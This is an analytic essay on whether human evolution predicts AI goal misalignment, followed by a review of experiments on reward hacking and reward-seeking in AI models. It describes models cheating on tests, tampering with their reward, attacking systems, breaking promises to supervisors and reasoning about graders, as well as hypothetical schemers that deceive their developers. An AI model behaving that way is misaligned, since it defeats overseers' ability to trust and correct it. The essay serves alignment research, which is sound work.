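Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the inner problem. Natural selection is the base optimiser, and its base objective is roughly inclusive fitness. Plants follow heuristics, but human brains search for ways to achieve goals, and those goals aren't inclusive fitness. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison won't "live up to intense scrutiny" and call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof (a single case showing that something can happen).

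### The argument from evolution

Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the example. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first published in 2022. Nate Soares, now its president, made a related case that year in *A central AI alignment problem*, and the two developed their views in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly this:

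1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive fitness over a very long period.
2. People nevertheless don't aim at inclusive fitness. They aim at things that used to go along with it.
3. This made little difference until human abilities had grown enormously, and then it made a large difference quickly.
4. Developers also shape AI systems by selecting for good results, and they don't know how to install a particular goal or check that it is there.
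5. Much more capable AI systems will have options that they never had in training.
6. A system with the wrong goal and those options could do catastrophic harm before anyone corrected it.

The human example is enough to support the weak conclusion that training a system on X need not produce a system that wants X. The whole list is needed to support the strong conclusion that greater capability will expose a large and dangerous gap between what developers intended and what AI systems pursue.

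The claims about people are reasonably well supported, although fitness was arguably never the target of selection, and Cannell regards eight billion humans as a success for evolution. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which criticises nearly every other use of the example, accepts the weak conclusion.

Yudkowsky argues that the gap is likely to widen because the world corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. A man who thinks a deep river is shallow will find out when he steps in. A diet drink doesn't correct a woman who wants sweetness rather than calories, because it gives her what she wants. Good reasoning also works in many unfamiliar situations, whereas a goal that matched the base objective in training may stop matching it in new ones. In MIRI's list, he sums this up as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment".

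Soares expects AI systems at some point to start working very well far outside their training environments, in areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' alignment won't carry over. In a follow-up, he says the turn is likely to break many of a system's earlier alignment properties.

In Yudkowsky's rough chronology, people still served inclusive fitness fairly well when they began farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Contraception and many other new technologies then arrived in a single burst near the end.

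### Genomes and weights

One objection is that the argument compares the wrong things. Natural selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain with reward circuits and an ability to learn, and a person then acquires most of their values over a lifetime. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI system's behaviour.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably specify an adult who wants inclusive fitness, so the absence of such adults is very weak evidence about what developers can achieve by training weights. It would be better evidence if developers tried to give an AI system its goals only by choosing its architecture and a few settings, such as how fast it learns, but nobody is trying to do that.

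Steve Byrnes suggests a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*:

| People | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| Adult | Trained system |

In this comparison, engineers take the place of natural selection. Byrnes expects them to design the learning algorithm themselves, because that is how they usually copy nature. To build a machine with flapping wings, for example, engineers studied how animals fly rather than breeding generations of machines. He adds that learning algorithms are simple enough for people to understand but take a lot of computation to run, which makes it hard to find one by automatic search. He admits that a language model such as GPT-3 also "learns" in a sense while processing a text, and that gradient descent found this ability without anyone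 designing it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies the same idea to contraception. An ancient forager and a modern office worker started with similar genomes but learned from birth in different surroundings, so they resemble the products of two separate training runs rather than one trained system in two environments. If we trained one network on French books and another on German ones, we wouldn't call it a failure of generalisation when they wrote in different languages.

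This is a good reason not to treat the whole of human history as training followed by deployment. But adults also encounter new options. A woman who was 35 when the contraceptive pill became available had grown up without it. Pope could reply that her brain was still learning, unlike a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Even so, if she had always wanted sex without pregnancy, that desire explains her decision to take the pill better than anything she had learned recently.

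Correcting the analogy also leaves the weak conclusion intact. If we compare AI training with a human lifetime, reward circuits correspond to the base objective, and people still come to want many things besides reward. Most would presumably refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that stimulated their pleasure centres, because they care about their friends and children, not only about how it feels to have them.

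Byrnes says that both ways of developing AI involve very difficult inner alignment problems, and he doesn't claim that his comparison makes AI safer. In a later essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares AI programmers to an imaginary designer who gave early humans a sensible set of tastes without foreseeing ice cream and cola. He finds reasons for both reassurance and concern, and ends up mostly pessimistic. The objection therefore undermines attempts to estimate the gap in AI systems from the gap in people, but it doesn't show that the gap in AI systems will be small.

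### Culture and the speed of the leap

Pope mainly disputes the idea that AI will repeat humanity's sudden rise. He thinks culture caused that rise. In most species, he argues, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genome remain, but humans found a way to pass on what they learn.

He roughly estimates how much difference this could make. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

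AI developers have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into a single large model. They don't train for billions of steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one, and thinks developers could study both processes in advance. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through most improvements in capability. For example, a method for training models on human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

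In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes the history. Animals pass on much without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have many brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it, which could help them learn by imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, it is surprising that such a large advantage remained unused.

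Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a new search process, in which ideas competed and spread, and that this process discovered fire, language and trade. He imagines a world where human ancestors can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent by reciting one exact string of 128 bits. They might have been able to recite it for ages, then benefited suddenly when someone found it. We don't know whether the human leap resembled this, or whether AI systems could make a similar discovery.

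Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so human brains didn't quickly lead to civilisation. Either Pope's bottleneck or a search that took a long time to find something important could explain the delay, so the timing doesn't settle the matter.

Pope also claims that if we understand what caused the leap in human abilities, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI progress at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one historical development doesn't normally make every comparison with that history worthless. Even if Pope is right about how fast human abilities grew, the people who used their growing knowledge to invent contraception still had drives that natural selection gave them.

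A gap between intended and actual goals can also open gradually, as it did when French couples limited the size of their families over several decades. Slow change gives developers more time to notice the gap. But Byrnes points out that the leap in human abilities involved generating ideas, selecting among them and accumulating them without limit, and that the AI models available when he wrote didn't do all of this to any significant degree. The success of alignment methods on those models is therefore limited evidence that the methods will work on systems that do.

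### Goals that an AI system can understand

AI developers are better placed than natural selection, which could not attach a desire directly to a learned concept. A language model that has learned to predict human writing has also learned a good deal about honesty, harm and what people mean by their requests. Further training could make it act on concepts it already has.

Understanding a goal doesn't mean having it, since people can understand inclusive fitness without trying to maximise it. We can infer little about AI training from this, however, because natural selection has had almost no time to act on people who understand inclusive fitness, whereas gradient descent can act on a model that already understands what its developers want.

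A more serious difficulty is that the model also understands many other possible goals. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors. Suppose raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one on 100 questions. They prefer the honest answer on 95 and mistakenly prefer the flattering one on the other five. A model that always answers honestly wins 95 comparisons, while one that gives the raters whatever they will approve of wins all 100. If the model understands both honesty and approval, the scores slightly favour pursuing approval.

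More training on the same ratings wouldn't fix this. Better ratings would help, but even perfect ratings would leave some uncertainty about the model's goal. Yudkowsky notes that an AI system with an unintended goal might give the desired answers to deceive its developers. This argument depends on the limits of what raters can see, not on human evolution.

### Breeding a sheepdog

Unlike the natural selection that produced humans, AI development has a purpose. Developers choose what a system learns from, test it and train it again if they dislike the results, which makes their work look more like domestication. Sheepdogs descend from wolves, yet they herd sheep without eating them because shepherds bred from the dogs that did this well. A shepherd whose dogs start nipping lambs can choose different parents for the next litter without understanding a dog's brain.

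Unlike the shepherd, developers can also add particular situations to the training data, invent temptations and run thousands of tests before releasing a system. An equivalent process in human evolution might have exposed early humans to contraceptives and selected for those who still wanted children.

But tests cover only situations that someone can arrange. If the shepherd is always present, a dog that leaves the sheep alone because it fears him looks the same as one that has no wish to bite them. He might discover the difference by hiding behind a wall. It is harder to test what an AI system would do if it could take control from its developers. They can't safely give it a real opportunity, a small-scale version may leave out what matters, and a sufficiently intelligent system might recognise a staged one.

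A dog also never becomes better than its owner at planning, whereas developers want AI systems that can solve problems the developers can't. The domestication comparison therefore gives us a reason to expect good behaviour in situations like the tests, but little information about systems much more capable than their testers.

Developers may also have less control over selection than a breeder does. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection, and that this will make them selfish and hungry for power. *The Selfish Machine*, a response to him, agrees that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under certain conditions. But market competition favours obedience if buyers prefer systems that follow instructions. If systems that ignore limits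 make more money, or can spread without anyone's permission, competition could favour the traits Hendrycks fears.

### The debate over the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Someone who knew only that natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food would have struggled to predict that their descendants would invent sucralose and buy it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between an AI system's training and what it comes to care about would be complicated, and perhaps impossible to predict even in principle.

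The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the comparison with human evolution shows that training a system towards a goal doesn't guarantee it will pursue that goal in new conditions, but is poor evidence of how hard alignment is. Evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to build AI systems that pursue their intended goals in unfamiliar conditions. Developers can also partly examine a network's internal workings and train it not to seek power.

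The book's defenders reply that MacAskill treats the evolution example as the whole argument. They say the example is meant to show that training can produce strange preferences, and that other premises explain why developers won't be able to fix them all. Some problems might appear only after an AI system has learned and deliberated a great deal, reconsidered its own goals or built another AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say the situation would be different if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution.

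This account is fairer to the book, but it also means that little of the support for the strong conclusion comes from human evolution. We would need separate evidence that the worst problems will stay hidden until it is too late.

Clara Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, also criticises the book, arguing that its confidence in disaster depends on a fast takeoff that it doesn't defend. In a fast takeoff, AI systems go rapidly from being worse than humans at most intellectual tasks to being better at them. The book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction, yet says that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, developers can learn from mistakes in less dangerous systems. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

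He has a point, because gradual improvement can still create an opportunity suddenly. A prisoner who digs through a wall at an inch a day still becomes able to leave on one particular day, and guards who had watched him in his cell for years would not necessarily know what he would do then. But if they inspected the wall, they would have many chances to stop him, so Collier is also right that continuous progress makes disaster much less certain.

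Collier doubts another of the book's arguments, that AI systems will have alien values because developers grow them through training rather than designing them by hand. The most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. She thinks it is easy to understand why chatbots flatter users and make them dependent, since flattery increases engagement and therefore profit. She also points out that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI systems by hand. This suggests that he reached his conclusion for reasons other than the way modern networks learn, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

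A strange goal isn't dangerous in every situation. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, part of a series on building powerful AI safely, Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. He aims to control both what AI systems want and what options they have, well enough to use their work. A system with an odd goal and few opportunities to do harm might still be useful, for example by helping developers make later systems safer.

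### What one species can support

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, says he keeps mentioning human evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. He doesn't think the differences between natural selection and gradient descent affect the lessons he draws from human evolution.

One example is enough for the weak conclusion. People are a counterexample to the claim that selection for a result always produces agents that want that result, however unusual their evolution was. The agent in the maze is another counterexample, and it doesn't depend on biology.

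The strong conclusion concerns how often large gaps occur and how dangerous they are, and one example is weak evidence about either. If evolution and AI training were both random draws from a collection of similar processes, and we began with no idea what share of them produce a general intelligence with the wrong goal, then after seeing one such case, a standard calculation would give a two-thirds probability that the next process would do the same. We could be 95 per cent confident only that the true share was above about 22 per cent. Even this estimate overstates the support for the strong conclusion, because the two processes differ in ways that probably matter, and it counts harmless gaps as well as catastrophic ones.

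Other animals don't add much to the sample. Kulveit says evolution kept the brains of every other species mostly aligned with fitness. There are exceptions, such as mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt, but none of those species developed general intelligence.

The human case is still useful as a warning. It raises questions for developers, such as which goals would have earned the same reward in training, and which new options would make those goals lead to different behaviour. But any successful way of aligning AI will have to differ from evolution somehow, so we can't infer which methods will work from the fact that evolution produced creatures with goals other than inclusive fitness.

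*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using evolution to predict AI systems' goals today with estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the size of a typical war. A broad comparison is reasonable when we have nothing better, as might have been true of AI in 2005. Researchers can now train an AI system on a chosen objective, change its surroundings and see what it pursues. These experiments have weaknesses, but they test the kind of system whose goals we want to predict.

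## Do trained AI systems come to pursue the measure they are selected on?

Suppose developers train an AI system to repair software by rewarding it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. Training might produce a system that aims to make programs work, which is what the developers want. It might instead produce a system with habits that usually accompanied passing, such as copying the style of nearby code. Or it might produce a system that aims to pass the tests, whether or not the program works.

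Human evolution mostly produced the second kind of result, with inclusive fitness as the nearest equivalent of a test score. Researchers can put an AI system in situations where its possible aims conflict and observe which one it pursues.

### Running past the coin

In an early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in new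 conditions but appears to pursue a different goal.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end, since the coin had always been beside it during training. To check, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Training had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin in one system, moving right and reaching the wall.

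In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. This resembles the human taste for sugar, which was more useful when sugar was scarce. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, though they say their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

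A little variety in training prevented much of the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for the baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. An agent trained by a different method, which let it keep learning in the altered levels without any information about reward, went back for coins it had passed.

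These agents are good examples of systems pursuing something that correlated with the intended goal. But their only input was the screen image, so they had little chance to learn that a program was scoring them. A language model's training data usually includes text about training, tests and graders (the programs or people that score its work), and the model often has access to some of the tests it has to pass.

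### Which motivations lead to selection?

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the "behavioural selection model" to work out which motivations training favours. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, summarises and extends the model.

We begin by drawing the causes of being selected. For the system that repairs software, a simple version is:

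code → passed tests → reward → training strengthens the reasoning behind the code → developers deploy the system → that reasoning influences what it does → later consequences

We place a candidate motivation on this graph by what it aims at. A liking for tidy code goes at the beginning, and a desire for reward goes in the middle. A desire to be deployed comes further along, and a desire for something the system could obtain after deployment, such as money, comes at the end.

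Finally, we ask whether a system with that motivation would act in ways that get it selected. A system that likes tidy code would do so only when tidy code passes the tests. A system that wants reward would do so whenever it can work out what earns reward. A system that wants money could also do so, if it realises that it must first do well in training. Mallen calls this last kind of system a schemer.

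A made-up example shows how a motivation could spread. Suppose a model reasons about what the tests check in 1 per cent of its attempts, and passes 80 per cent of the time when it does and 60 per cent when it doesn't. If each round of training increases each kind of reasoning in proportion to its success, the odds that the model reasons about the tests rise by a third per round. After 16 rounds, it does so in about half of its attempts. But if its ordinary programming improves until it passes 80 per cent of the time without reasoning about the tests, that reasoning stops spreading.

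The intended motivation can earn just as much reward if the tests are good, since a system that wants working programs will then pass them. The model therefore narrows down the possible motivations but doesn't predict which of those with equally high rewards will result. That depends on other things, such as how easily training can produce each one.

### From reward-seeking to fitness-seeking

Mallen argues that the usual discussion of reward-seeking is too narrow, because the reasons for expecting an AI system to want reward are also reasons for expecting it to want other things close to selection on the causal graph. He calls systems with any of these aims fitness-seekers.

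A typical reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another system might care only about the reward that follows its current action. If developers give one reward at the end of each task, these two systems behave identically in training. A third system might want developers to deploy it, and would give up reward to make that happen.

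These differences affect what developers can detect. Mallen considers having developers honestly offer a system control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. A system that wanted immediate reward should accept if it believed the offer, even though the developers might then replace it, while a system that wanted to be deployed should refuse. Mallen worries that if developers keep training away the motivations they notice, the ones they don't notice will remain.

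As with the annual plants, "fitness" refers to a single aim for an AI system only if we specify the action, episode or deployment.

One objection is that a set of separate habits could earn just as much reward. A model might learn separate ways to fix database errors, speed up slow programs and answer customers politely, without pursuing any goal common to all three. Mallen calls such a set a "kludge" and accepts that it could fit the selection process as well as fitness-seeking does.

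Training on varied tasks might favour a single goal, satisfying the grader, because the model can practise it on every task. Fixing database errors may teach it nothing about customers, but working out what the grader wants could help with both. But a model that knows the grader wants a faster program still has to know how to write one, and once it does, it may not need to think about the grader. General skills such as arithmetic also help with many tasks without being about reward. Variety in training therefore favours reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader helps across tasks more than these skills do. Otherwise the model could end up with a mix of separate goals, and humans, who have separate drives, are a precedent for that.

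### Training on tasks that reward cheating

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by interfering with a test rather than fixing the program. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They trained the models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented documents, and only two of the four started cheating.

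The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. In runs where models had learned about the loopholes from documents and then cheated, the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent over six tests. Much of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65 per cent in one run and 15 per cent in another. The documents alone had also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so the cheating can't explain all of it.

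What a model learns from cheating also seems to depend on how the developers present it, so selection for the same behaviour can produce different motivations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never did. When the training prompts described hacking as acceptable, however, models that hacked scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to. Teaching a model the same attitude through documents changed its stated beliefs but did not give the same protection against misalignment.

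Anthropic's largest published experiment of this kind used more realistic training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable. They think this plausibly approximates what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking in its normal training.

The resulting model cheated on tests, and in simulations it also attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning focused heavily on the grader or the score. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

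The model appeared aligned when no grader was apparent or when misbehaving would not have earned more reward. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. It therefore looks like a reward-seeker in the narrow sense, and these findings don't support the idea that reward hacking leads to a desire for deployment or lasting influence. But its good behaviour elsewhere made its misalignment hard to detect with ordinary tests.

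Some evidence of similar motives comes from outside deliberate experiments. In July, AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

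If a grader rewards honest answers, a model's honest answers don't show whether it is pursuing honesty or reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, separates the two by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

They start with unimportant choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks in a program. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes. They train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The measure is

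gap = (rate of single quotes in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy)

If the first copy used single quotes 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to mention both the grader and the users because, in earlier trials where the documents mentioned only one, models inferred that others would want the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

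To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

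They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. It changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. So the later versions weren't simply becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences.

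The researchers also looked at honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often two of the versions broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The result was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

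Both kinds of document made the early version break fewer promises than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest in general. That could lower both figures in a table row, but it would not explain why the difference between them is so much larger in the second row. The rise was weaker on some sets of coding tasks than on others. The late version's behaviour is also weak evidence of how the public release of o3 behaved, because OpenAI added safety training afterwards.

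The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards hacking therefore seems to increase sensitivity to the grader.

### Is the score a represented goal?

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good answer to every training problem. The seedling that bends towards the window and the agent that runs to the right also succeed without representing the measure they are selected on. Højmark and colleagues therefore call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, or some other part of the process that judges it, and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards.

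The most obvious evidence is what models write while they reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, discuss models that reason about how someone might be grading or overseeing them when the task doesn't mention grading or oversight. They report on OpenAI's alignment blog that this became more common during part of the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, including in games.

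*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and disputes this interpretation. It also quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own statement that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, and that it may be hard to tell whether a model reasons this way for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Written reasoning is also incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. They must have taken some of those actions without mentioning a grader.

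Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. By itself, this shows only that the model had information about grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is a stronger result because it shows that the representation influenced the model's behaviour.

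Together with the experiments that changed models' beliefs, this is fairly good evidence that some models represent what a grader rewards and use it to choose what to do. That is close to a represented goal as defined here. But such a model might want approval for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid retraining. It might also have come to believe that whatever earns reward is what its users want. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between wanting reward for itself and wanting it as a means. They also allow for a model seeking reward in one kind of task but not another, which fits the model that cheated when graded but otherwise behaved well.

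### Does it grow with capability?

The o3 results are the best evidence that reward-seeking can increase as a model becomes more capable. But the later versions had also had more reinforcement learning, and the study can't separate its effect from that of greater capability. Training on more textbooks, for example, might make a model much better at mathematics without increasing its reward-seeking.

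Comparisons between models don't show cheating and misalignment rising steadily with capability. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment with documents, the smaller of the two models that learned to cheat was more misaligned than the larger one. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible programming problems less often than any other model in the comparison, at 37.5 per cent under one set of conditions and 20 per cent under another. But METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Companies also work hard to train cheating out of their models, so these figures partly measure how well they succeeded.

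Greater capability makes the problem harder to control, because a model that programs better can find more loopholes and better guess what a grader checks. In its assessment of its own models' security incidents, Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Hägele and colleagues likewise expected more capable models to be better at learning a wrongly rewarded objective. This is a reason to expect stronger reward-seeking where training rewards it, but it doesn't mean that greater capability by itself makes models seek reward.

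### Learning about the grader before selection ends

Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, but a language model can contain information about graders before reinforcement learning begins and acquire more during training. If reasoning about a grader increases the model's reward, the next weight update can make that reasoning more common.

Wanting descendants probably made little difference to what our ancestors did, but an AI model trained with faulty graders faces many situations in which pursuing reward changes its behaviour. If 2 per cent of a million graded attempts contain a loophole, the model has 20,000 opportunities to get more reward by pursuing the score than by doing the task. It also gets feedback quickly, whereas an animal can learn only from its own offspring.

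So the fact that people don't desire inclusive fitness is weak evidence that AI systems won't come to want reward. The difference in timing also helps developers, who can fix a loophole or change their instructions during training.

Learning within a human lifetime is a more reassuring comparison, since most people would presumably refuse a machine that stimulated their pleasure centres. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that they wrongly expect such stimulation to be unrewarding, and asks how well training on human feedback gives AI models a similar resistance. But hardly anyone has tried the machine, whereas a model that finds a loophole in training gets the reward and becomes more likely to look for another. The Efe's craving for tobacco may be a closer comparison, because they had already smoked it.
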